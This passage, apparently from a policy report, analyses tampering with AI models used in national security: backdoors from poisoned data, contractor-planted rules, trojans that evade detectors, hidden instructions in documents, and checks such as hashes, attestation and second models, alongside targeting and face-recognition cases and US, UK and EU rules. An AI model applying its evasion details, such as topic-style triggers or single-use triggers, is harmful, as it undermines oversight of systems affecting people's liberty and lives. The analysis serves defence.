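| hardware attestation | the machine loaded the approved software and weights | the weights changed later, or the chip itself is corrupt |
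| separation of duties | one person alone could not approve a change | two people colluded, or an intruder used both accounts |
| comparison of independently built models | the models agreed on these inputs | they share a fault |
| test in the deployed form | the version in use did well on the test inputs | nobody tried the trigger |

The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs the hash with a secret key. The agency recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. A match does not rule out that the model was poisoned before the developer signed it.

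Hardware attestation extends the idea to a running machine. As the machine starts, a security chip adds each component it loads to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, next component)

The chip then signs the final record. Changing any component changes the record, so the agency can detect tampering by comparing it with the expected value. If the chip takes these measurements only at start-up, it will miss an intruder who later alters the weights in memory. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Reese and colleagues cite as a model for protecting AI systems, limits how long such changes last by regularly replacing its computing environments with fresh ones.

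Large training sets are hard to audit for poisoned documents. In the 250-document study, the poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the same share of documents were poisoned, reviewers would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and they would then have to recognise it.

Hashes can show whether data has changed since somebody checked it. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and security researcher Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker can buy an expired address and put new pictures there. A developer who recorded a hash of each original picture would notice the swap.

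### An example: a model that sorts documents

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 documents a day and wants a model to mark each one as urgent, routine or discard. It downloads an open-weight language model, pays a contractor to fine-tune it on 50,000 labelled documents, compresses the model's weights to 4 bits each and runs it on its own servers. This example is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated most of the attacks discussed here on other models.

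| Alteration | Check most likely to catch it | How it could remain |
|---|---|---|
| an impostor uploads an altered copy of the model | the developer's signature | the agency took the public key from the impostor's page |
| poisoned web text gave the original model a backdoor | trigger inversion | the trigger is a topic or a style |
| the contractor teaches the model to discard documents that name one shipping company | an audit of the labels | the labels look reasonable one at a time |
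| the model misbehaves only after compression | tests on the compressed file | the behaviour also needs a trigger |
| an administrator swaps the file after approval | a hash check or attestation | the administrator can also change the approved hash |
| an intruder alters the weights in memory | a second model on separate hardware | the change lasts only a few minutes |
| a document contains a hidden instruction | a second model | both models obey it |

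Whether a check catches the contractor's alteration depends on how the agency uses it. Say the company's name normally appears in one document in 20,000. If the contractor needed 250 examples to teach the rule, the name would appear in 0.5% of the training set, 100 times its usual rate. Someone who read a few hundred documents might easily miss this, but software that counted names could find it in seconds.

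If the audit fails, the model will discard about 15 documents about the company each month. Staff who read a random 1% of all discards would have only a 14% chance of seeing even one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁵), and might dismiss a single one as an ordinary mistake.

A second model from another developer, fine-tuned without the contractor's labels, would give the agency a better chance of detecting the tampering. Suppose two models that had not been tampered with would disagree on 3% of documents, or 300 a day. The contractor's rule adds one disagreement every two days, which a reviewer checking them one by one would probably overlook. But if the agency sorted a month's disagreements by company, it would find that the models disagreed on nearly all of the 15 documents that named the targeted company, where it would expect one disagreement at most.

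An attacker who uses the trigger in only one document leaves no such pattern. The agency can still limit the damage by keeping discarded documents searchable, so that an analyst who later takes an interest in the company can find them.

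## How consequences for people and society raise the required assurance

To decide how much assurance a model needs, an agency has to consider what a wrong answer would do to people and whether anyone could correct it in time. A model with a 1% chance of tampering may be good enough for sorting documents, since an analyst can retrieve one that was wrongly discarded, but much too risky for choosing targets, because nobody can undo a missile strike.

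### Harms to individuals

If a model wrongly links someone to a terrorist group, an agency may put that person on a watchlist, read their messages or refuse them entry to the country. Surveillance also exposes the friends and relatives who write to them.

Such mistakes can take years to correct. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the US no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and a federal judge did not order the government to correct its records until 2014. No algorithm was involved, but a model that made the same kind of mistake could repeat it thousands of times.

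*False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman was jailed after face recognition software misidentified her. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. This was an ordinary criminal case, and the complaint gives only her side.

In war, a mistaken identification can kill. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that a study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

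### Harms to societies

Some harms reach people no model has assessed. A false report can start or widen a war, as the one about the Chinese ship might have done. An attacker who poisons a military's data may intend only to fool a targeting system, but Homeland Security News Wire warns that this could cause economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation.

Surveillance can harm a society even when each scan does very little harm to the person scanned. If people expect agents to identify everyone at a protest, some will stay home, and none of them can prove in court that a particular scan injured them. An unlawful program can therefore grow very large before anyone has grounds to challenge it.

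Agencies lose public confidence after serious errors and then have trouble persuading people when they are right. In early 2022, some European officials doubted accurate American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at 168 or more.

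The school building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which continued to list the school as a military facility. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.

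People disagree about what AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. US Central Command, which ran the operation, used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and prioritise targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Pentagon investigators found some of the command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school* reports that unnamed officials had earlier told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike.

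These accounts are compatible, because software can process a database entry as its makers intended while its users count on a check that it doesn't perform. However, the finding about overreliance comes from officials who described an unpublished investigation to Bloomberg, and most later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting. According to The Straits Times, Pentagon officials were planning in October 2026 to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the United States denies.

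The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes repeated reviews of the target by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, all of whom reportedly remained confident that the site was military. They apparently all relied on the same database entry, so their agreement added little evidence. The command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team examined the site.

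Nobody has alleged tampering at Minab, but the reviewers would have had no more reason to question the entry if an adversary had altered it.

Establishing whether an algorithm contributed to a particular death can be even harder when a command acknowledges using algorithms only in general terms. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify targets. The Iraqi government said the strikes also hit its security forces and civilian sites, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Neither statement shows whether an algorithm had identified the places where Iraq reported harm.

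### Face recognition on American streets

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to photograph a face and search government databases for a match. The app draws on about 200 million images, and Illinois and Chicago say in a lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Protesters & Immigrants as Part of Facial Recognition Push* (2026).

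That month, agents surrounded Abdikafi Abdullahi, an Uber driver and US citizen, in a car park at Minneapolis airport. Video shows an officer scanning his face. Abdullahi says the app returned the profile of a man named Ali. The officers tried again, could not identify him and left. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) declined to answer questions about the incident and has not disclosed the app's error rate, according to Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America’s surveillance future* (2026).

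In another case, the app reportedly gave two different wrong names for a woman in detention. tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that relays The Guardian's reporting, adds that agents have sometimes ignored documents that contradicted the app. DHS denies that the app violates constitutional rights or privacy, and says it uses a high match threshold and searches only limited immigration databases.

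A stop can be wrongful even when the face match is correct. Agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutiérrez, a US citizen who had no physical ID with him, and then scanned his face with an app. The scan confirmed what he had told them, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*, and they released him after driving him around for about an hour. Without the app they might have held him longer. But agents who can check anyone in seconds may be more willing to stop people for no good reason.

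### Why most alarms about rare targets are false

Even a very accurate model produces mostly false alarms if it searches a large population for a few people. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its model detects 99% of targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

true matches = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false matches = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of flagged people who are targets = 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

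An official who hears that the model is 99% accurate may assume that a flagged person is almost certainly a target, when only about one in a hundred flagged people is. For half of the flagged people to be targets, the false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same two rates, a second check would leave about 98 targets and 10 innocent people flagged, so 91% of those people would be targets. A second face recognition system that examines the same blurred photograph would not make independent errors.

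Searching a large collection of faces has a similar problem. The expected number of false matches is the number of images multiplied by the chance that a given image wrongly matches. If that chance were one in a billion, searching 200 million images for someone who isn't among them would produce 0.2 false matches on average. Even a high match threshold, which DHS says the app uses, can therefore be too low for a very large collection.

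### The probability needed before acting

Whether a 1% chance justifies action depends on the action. Let q be the probability that a flagged person really is a target. Let B be the benefit of acting against a real target and C the cost of acting against an innocent person, both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of acting is:

qB − (1 − q)C

This is greater than zero only if:

q > C / (B + C)

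If wrongful action does as much harm as rightful action does good, the agency should act only when q is above 50%. If the harm is 99 times the good, q has to exceed 99%. A 1% chance could justify rereading a file, provided that rereading an innocent person's file does less than 1/99 as much harm as rereading a target's file does good, but it would not come close to justifying an arrest.

The probability q must also be realistic. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its stated confidence was 90%, according to Military Times. An officer who believed the 90% figure would act even if a wrongful strike did almost nine times as much harm as a rightful one did good. At 25%, acting makes sense only if a wrongful strike does less than a third as much harm as a rightful one does good.

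### How much tampering a decision can tolerate

The same threshold limits the chance of tampering that an agency can accept. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before anyone consults the model and t, as before, the chance of a forced "yes". After a "yes", the odds that the claim is true must exceed C/B:

likelihood ratio × p/(1 − p) > C/B

Since the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/t, relying on the model alone requires:

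t < (B/C) × p/(1 − p)

At p = 1%, the limit is about 1% if C equals B, and about 0.01% if C is 99 times B. Independent evidence relaxes it. If another source makes the claim k times more likely in odds terms, the right-hand side is multiplied by k:

| Cost of wrongful action | Probability needed to act | Limit on t, model alone | Limit on t, k = 10 | Limit on t, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = B | 50% | 1% | 10% | none |
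| C = 9B | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| C = 99B | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The entry "none" means that the other evidence would justify acting without the model.

The limit on t is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes a model that makes no mistakes of its own. If the model has a false-alarm rate f when nobody interferes, the requirement becomes:

t + (1 − t)f < (B/C) × p/(1 − p)

Ordinary mistakes and forced answers thus count against the same allowance. In the screening example, p/(1 − p) is about 0.001% and f is 0.1%, so even if C equals B, the model's own false alarms are about 100 times the allowance. Perfect protection against tampering would therefore not make it safe to detain people based on the model's output alone.

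Showing that t is below 0.01% would be very hard. A negative result from the trojan detector in the earlier example reduces a 5% suspicion only to about 0.6%. Three such detectors with independent errors would reduce it to about 0.007%, but an adversary who knew about them could build a trojan that evades all three. The detectors would also miss a forged document in the files the model searches. For the most serious decisions, independent evidence is usually a more realistic way to meet the threshold than increasingly strict checks on the model.

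These figures assume that the adversary forces the model to answer "yes" regardless of the truth, that p does not already include the model's answer, and that the adversary does not control the corroborating source. The formula also assumes that officials can express B and C in the same units. They can't do this precisely for a life and a foiled plot, but a rough ratio still shows whether a 5% chance of tampering is slightly too high or hundreds of times too high.

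### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A large C can represent the harm of a wrongful killing, but the formula compares only acting now with never acting. An agency can often wait and learn more. If waiting reveals the truth at a cost of w, it is better than acting immediately whenever:

w < (1 − q)C

Suppose C is 9B and q is 90%, so the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. The agency should then be willing to give up as much as 0.9B to wait for the truth. Officials who delay boarding a ship by a day may lose little, since they can probably still find it. They would lose more by waiting if the target were about to disappear.

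The planners of the first strikes on Iran had little time for their huge target list. But the school was a fixed building with its own website, and the effort of checking that one target again would probably have been very small compared with the harm of striking it wrongly.

### People who cannot contest a decision

The harm from an error also depends on whether the person affected can challenge it. Abdullahi knew that agents were scanning him, and he could film them and dispute the result. Someone whose visa application fails because of a secret match may never learn that a model was involved, so the error can persist and affect later decisions.

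Secrecy also hides errors from the agency. Successful appeals show where a model goes wrong, and without them an agency may mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of errors. If an adversary altered the model to flag innocent people, those people would be among the first to notice, but only if someone told them why they were being stopped.

If full disclosure would reveal a source, a lawyer with security clearance or an independent reviewer could challenge the evidence on behalf of the person affected. They may lack facts that the person could supply, but they could still show that a decision depended on a single unverified match.

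The dead and their families have even less recourse. Crootof writes that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm in war, and she argues for a system that would compensate victims without requiring proof of a war crime. Such a system would also give armed forces a financial reason to count C fully, which they may not do when the harm falls on foreign civilians.

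### Unequal error rates

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1 million of the 10 million people in the screening example belong to a minority, and the model wrongly flags 0.55% of them and 0.05% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the minority accounts for about 5,500 of the 10,000 false matches, and its members are 11 times as likely as other people to be wrongly flagged.

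These numbers are invented, but research has found higher face recognition error rates for women and people with darker skin, as tportal notes. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the technology's consequences fall unevenly by race. Their article is an opinion piece, and measuring the app's own disparity would require error rates for each group. If agents scan one group more often, its members will suffer more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

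Lowering the threshold for one group and raising it for another may equalise the false-alarm rates, but it also changes how many real targets the agency misses in each. An agency should at least publish the false-alarm and miss rates for each group, or give them to its overseers, because nobody can tell from an average which groups the errors affect most.

### Harm from delay and missed threats

People also die when agencies act too late. If failing to act against a real target costs D, the threshold falls to:

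q > C / (B + C + D)

If C is 99B, adding a D of 98B lowers the threshold from 99% to 50%. The permitted chance of tampering also rises, because B + D replaces B in the formula. A missile warning from a model may therefore deserve attention on much weaker evidence than a recommendation to arrest someone.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more targets. Suppose a stricter setting in the screening example cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001% but also lowers the detection rate to 80%. The agency would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, but miss 20 targets instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 19 additional missed targets would do and whether the agency has other ways to find them.

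The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that moving too slowly on AI would let competitors overtake the United States, harming its security and eroding safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide. This is a reason to develop and test models quickly, but a much weaker reason to act on a particular doubtful output, because competition doesn't make that output more reliable.

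A better argument for faster adoption is that people working without AI also make deadly mistakes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a human. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab. An adversary who tampered with it to raise false alarms would do limited damage, but hiding real discrepancies could be fatal if staff had stopped checking for themselves.

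Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 people. The crew had reported the plane as descending when the ship's combat system showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crootof instead attributes the shootdown mainly to automation bias, because the system labelled the plane as a fighter.

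Arguments based on missed threats can justify almost anything, because officials can always imagine a large enough D. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to treat even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty. The formula supports acting at 1% only if B + D is at least 99 times C. That might hold for questioning a scientist, but it is much harder to defend for starting a war, because C then includes the deaths the war would cause.

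### The 2024 framework's categories

The Biden administration tried to match safeguards to consequences in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact, which required agencies to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions before using it. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum behind the framework in June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The categories are still a useful example of how to grade decisions.

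| Subject | Prohibited | Presumed high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| individual rights | tracking people solely because they exercise protected rights | classifying someone as a terrorist or other threat in a way that could affect their liberty, job or entry |
| biometrics | inferring religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometrics alone | identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action |
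| immigration | making the final decision on someone's status | controlling or significantly influencing that decision |
| intelligence reports | issuing a report based solely on AI without a sufficient warning | using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis |
| weapons | estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | handling sensitive nuclear, chemical or biological materials that could become weapons by accident |

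The framework also prohibited removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A use outside the listed activities counted as high-impact if the model's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights or national security. Agencies could go ahead with a high-impact use only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks, which is close to comparing B with C.

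The framework set no numerical limit on errors or tampering, presumably because no single limit would suit every use. It also protected some affected people more than others. Federal employees were to be notified when AI informed an adverse decision about their job, and given a way to appeal where practicable, according to AGORA's copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The framework gave no equivalent right to a traveller whom a model had classified as a threat, although other laws might.

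### Two hard cases for the categories

Maven's use at Minab is hard to classify. Choosing targets was not on the high-impact list, and the framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive. Maven helped people choose targets but did not fire the missiles. Under the general test, the command could have argued that the database entry was the principal basis for the strike and that Maven only processed it.

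However, if the investigators' reported findings are right, some staff treated the absence of a warning from Maven as reassurance. The framework's test concerns a model's output, and agencies may not count silence as an output, though it can influence a decision as much as a written recommendation. If staff took the silence to mean that no civilians were present, they were using Maven for something close to the prohibited kind of casualty estimate, unless somebody had rigorously tested it for that purpose. A clearer test would be whether a different response from the model could have changed the decision. At Minab it could have, since a warning about the school might have led someone to look again.

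The framework covered only AI in national security systems, so a face recognition app that immigration agents used on the street might have come under separate rules for civilian agencies. Had the framework applied, real-time identification "based solely on biometrics" for law enforcement would have been automatically presumed high-impact. But the agents who stopped Abdullahi had also remarked on his accent and asked for proof of citizenship, so their agency could have said that it wasn't relying solely on biometrics. A weak additional reason like this could have removed the presumption without making the match any more reliable.

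The ban on letting AI make final immigration decisions has a similar gap. An agent who always accepts the app's answer, even when a valid document contradicts it, formally makes the decision but adds no check. Agencies could measure how common this is by including known wrong matches in training exercises and counting how many the agents reject. If agents reject almost none, the agency should assess the app as though it were making the decisions.

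## What the rules on national security AI require

No single American law requires a national security model to be explainable, citable and hard to alter. Directives 203 and 206 govern how intelligence analysts reason and cite sources. Duties concerning the model itself come from a list of ethical principles, a statute, another directive, a presidential memorandum and the annual defence acts. Most of these require an agency to have a process, such as an audit, and let the agency decide what counts as passing.

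### The 2020 principles and the statute

In July 2020 ODNI published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. The six principles commit agencies to obey the law, to be transparent and accountable, to keep AI objective and equitable, to apply human judgement, to make systems secure and resilient, and to draw on science. The security principle is the most relevant to tampering because it commits agencies to practices that limit an adversary's influence over a model. The principles do not set a pass-or-fail test for models. A companion framework gives staff questions to ask, including how well users need to understand an output.

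Congress gave the principles some legal weight in December 2022 through a statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, that requires the Director of National Intelligence to write AI policies consistent with them for the agencies. The text appears in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. Amendments in 2023 listed what the policies must cover, including continuous monitoring, the conditions for retraining or retiring a model, and the documents an auditor should receive.

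The director must also specify when agencies should test models against techniques meant to undermine their "availability, integrity, or privacy". This clause directly addresses tampering, which undermines a model's integrity. But it does not require agencies to test every model, and a policy that called for such tests only on target-recognition software would arguably satisfy it.

Congress amended the statute again in December 2025. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must now set testing standards proportionate to risk for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. The list of qualities to test includes performance, safety, transparency and trustworthiness, but not integrity or security by name. Officials, as well as adversaries, can have reasons to want a model to give certain answers. Congress also stated that the new provisions don't authorise officials to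 make a supplier alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

### What Directive 505 requires of agencies

The statute mainly binds the director, while Directive 505 binds the agencies. Avril Haines signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before she left office and less than four weeks after the deadline Congress set for the policies.

An ODNI directive requires each agency to make its AI auditable, including the hardware, software and data, and to audit it periodically. Agencies must also track each model's provenance until they retire it and enter the model in a central registry that other agencies can search. If one agency discovered a backdoor, it could use the registry to find out who else was using the same model. But the directive lets the chief AI officer decide what an entry contains and does not require a hash, so an entry might not let anyone confirm that the file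 in use is the one the agency registered.

Agencies must test for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. Such tests can catch drift and crude sabotage, but not a dormant backdoor. Another rule requires agencies to give 30 days' notice of any planned change to a system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. If the change is unexpected, they must give notice as soon as practicable. This rule would cover a supplier's update if the agency knew about it.

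Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject its findings. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an explanation, but it doesn't require a model to give reasons, or any reasons it gives to be faithful. An analyst who receives one fluent paragraph can accept or reject it but may have little basis for that decision.

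An agency can waive the minimum practices for managing risk. It must report the waiver to the chief AI officer within three days, and ODNI's civil liberties officer can then see it. The directive does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Three of its four pillars are adoption, adaptation and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source technology from several suppliers where possible. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties and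 forbids the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

The remaining pillar, assurance, requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, none of which is the same as being explainable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one also does so outside them. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Steerability is the ability to shape a model's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Anyone who gains access to the controls can use this ability, so it is an advantage only if the agency guards them well.

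The memorandum set these deadlines, among others:

| Deadline | What agencies had to produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | a policy for governing AI in national security systems; an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons; a classified annex |
| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | faster purchasing of advanced models from several suppliers; a joint strategy with baseline security practices; standard methods for testing and verifying AI |

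Faster purchasing and better testing had the same deadline, but White House officials had to review the security strategy and the testing methods before publication, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that review. Agencies could therefore start buying models faster before they had a common way to test them.

### The supplier as a possible source of tampering

The assurance pillar also contains the memorandum's most direct rule on tampering. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary is able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House's *Fact Sheet* summarises this as a rule that no entity can disable, degrade or modify such a system without prior approval.

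The memorandum and the fact sheet word the rule differently. In the memorandum, approval seems to apply only to modifications, so a supplier's ability to switch a system off would be forbidden even if the government had agreed to it. The word "prior" appears only in the fact sheet. The memorandum names companies and adversaries, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a government administrator who alters a model out of a personal grudge.

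The rule covers unauthorised changes by a model's supplier as well as by foreign intelligence services. A supplier that switched to a compressed copy without disclosing it would probably break the rule if the model's answers changed, although the memorandum does not define "material modification".

A contract can bind only the supplier, not an adversary. If a rule says no adversary may have the *capability* to alter a system, then taken literally it requires the system to be tamper-proof, which is unrealistic. The agency also needs to check that the supplier keeps its promise, using hashes if the agency holds its own copy of the weights and attestation if it reaches the model over the supplier's network.

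Approval can also delay repairs. If a supplier discovers a backdoor and has a corrected model ready, but officials take two weeks to approve it, analysts will have to use a model known to be compromised or go without one. An agency could avoid this by agreeing in advance on an emergency procedure that includes a record of exactly what the supplier changed.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

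Supplier control had already become a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the armed forces could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January strategy had called for models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.

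The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a commander could not ask a contractor for permission mid-mission. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. When the talks failed, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

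In court, government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might disable its model or alter the model's behaviour during military operations if the company thought its restrictions had been broken. Anthropic said it did not have the access to do either once the model was running on the government's classified systems.

A written restriction is not tampering, because both sides know about it, and a model that refuses a request does so openly. Either can still leave a commander without a tool at a bad moment, which is a problem of availability. An alteration that users could not see would be a problem of integrity, and whether it is possible depends on how the agency runs the model. The company cannot change weights on an isolated network that it cannot reach, but it still trains the next version and could alter that before delivery. The same is true of every supplier, including the eight companies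 with which the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026.

The memorandum followed in June and does not mention Anthropic. It requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A client alert in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* interprets the termination requirement as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That reading is plausible after the February dispute, but the memorandum refers only to a "pattern of conduct" and does not expressly forbid usage restrictions.

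### Directive 505 after the rescission of NSM-25

The June memorandum rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024 and its "associated guidance". Parts of Directive 505 still rely on these withdrawn documents. The directive requires the intelligence community's framework for managing AI risk to include, at a minimum, the restrictions and practices in NSM-25 and its companion framework. It also requires agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with both.

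The directive's other duties do not depend on NSM-25, because ODNI also based the directive on the National Security Act and the 2022 statute, which still requires policies on monitoring, audits and testing. The most natural reading is that the registry, provenance tracking and audits remain in force, while the risk framework lacks agreed contents. The memorandum separately tells agencies to update their existing policies, which suggests that it did not abolish them, though someone could argue that the whole directive was associated guidance because ODNI wrote it partly to advance NSM-25.

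No replacement for the directive appears to be public. ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*, published ahead of a conference in September 2026, reported that ODNI was still working on a policy blueprint and standards for AI. The new policy for national security systems may be late, or agencies may have it in classified form, and an outsider can't tell which.

The Department of Homeland Security's own new rules took effect in September and also cover its intelligence staff and national security systems. The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of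 the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The department kept its ban on arrests based solely on an AI output.

### What the defence acts require on AI security

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) review its AI provisions in *The NDAA*. Section 1513 is the most relevant to tampering. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, then to apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules or a similar measure. The Pentagon had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026.

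The section also tells the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, because Hegseth's strategy includes lines such as "speed wins". They suggest that Congress may need to be persistent to make sure the Pentagon really weighs the two.

Section 1533 requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's models. The method is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028, more than two years after the act passed. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have very few users. An imagery tool used by a whole command might qualify, while a targeting aid used by 40 specialists would not, even though a wrong answer from it could do far more harm.

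Under the act's intelligence provisions, the director had to require the removal of DeepSeek's application from the agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security purposes. The removal provision covers the application and any successor application or service, but does not mention the downloadable model weights.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is more specific about records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams using AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Approved AI services must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. It covers software development, so it would not have required the analyst in the Chinese ship case to record which chatbot produced the report.

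The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 act include provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Rules in Britain and Europe, and joint guidance

Unlike the American rules, Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a legal right to obtain, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results MI5, MI6 or GCHQ has applied to them. The service can refuse where an exemption is necessary to protect national security, and someone who doesn't know that a model assessed them is unlikely to ask.

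The Ministry of Defence's internal rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), make named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the department. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more technical. For example, it calls for developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, so that users can check the components.

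The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk civilian systems to protect them, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements are more detailed than those in the American statute. However, the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves national security to member states. A border agency's face recognition system may therefore have to meet stricter requirements than an intelligence service's.

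The exclusion depends on how an organisation uses the system. If a police force borrows an army's image classifier for ordinary law enforcement, the act applies to that use. Intelligence services may also benefit indirectly when they buy a commercial product that its developer has secured for civilian customers, as long as nobody has since modified it.

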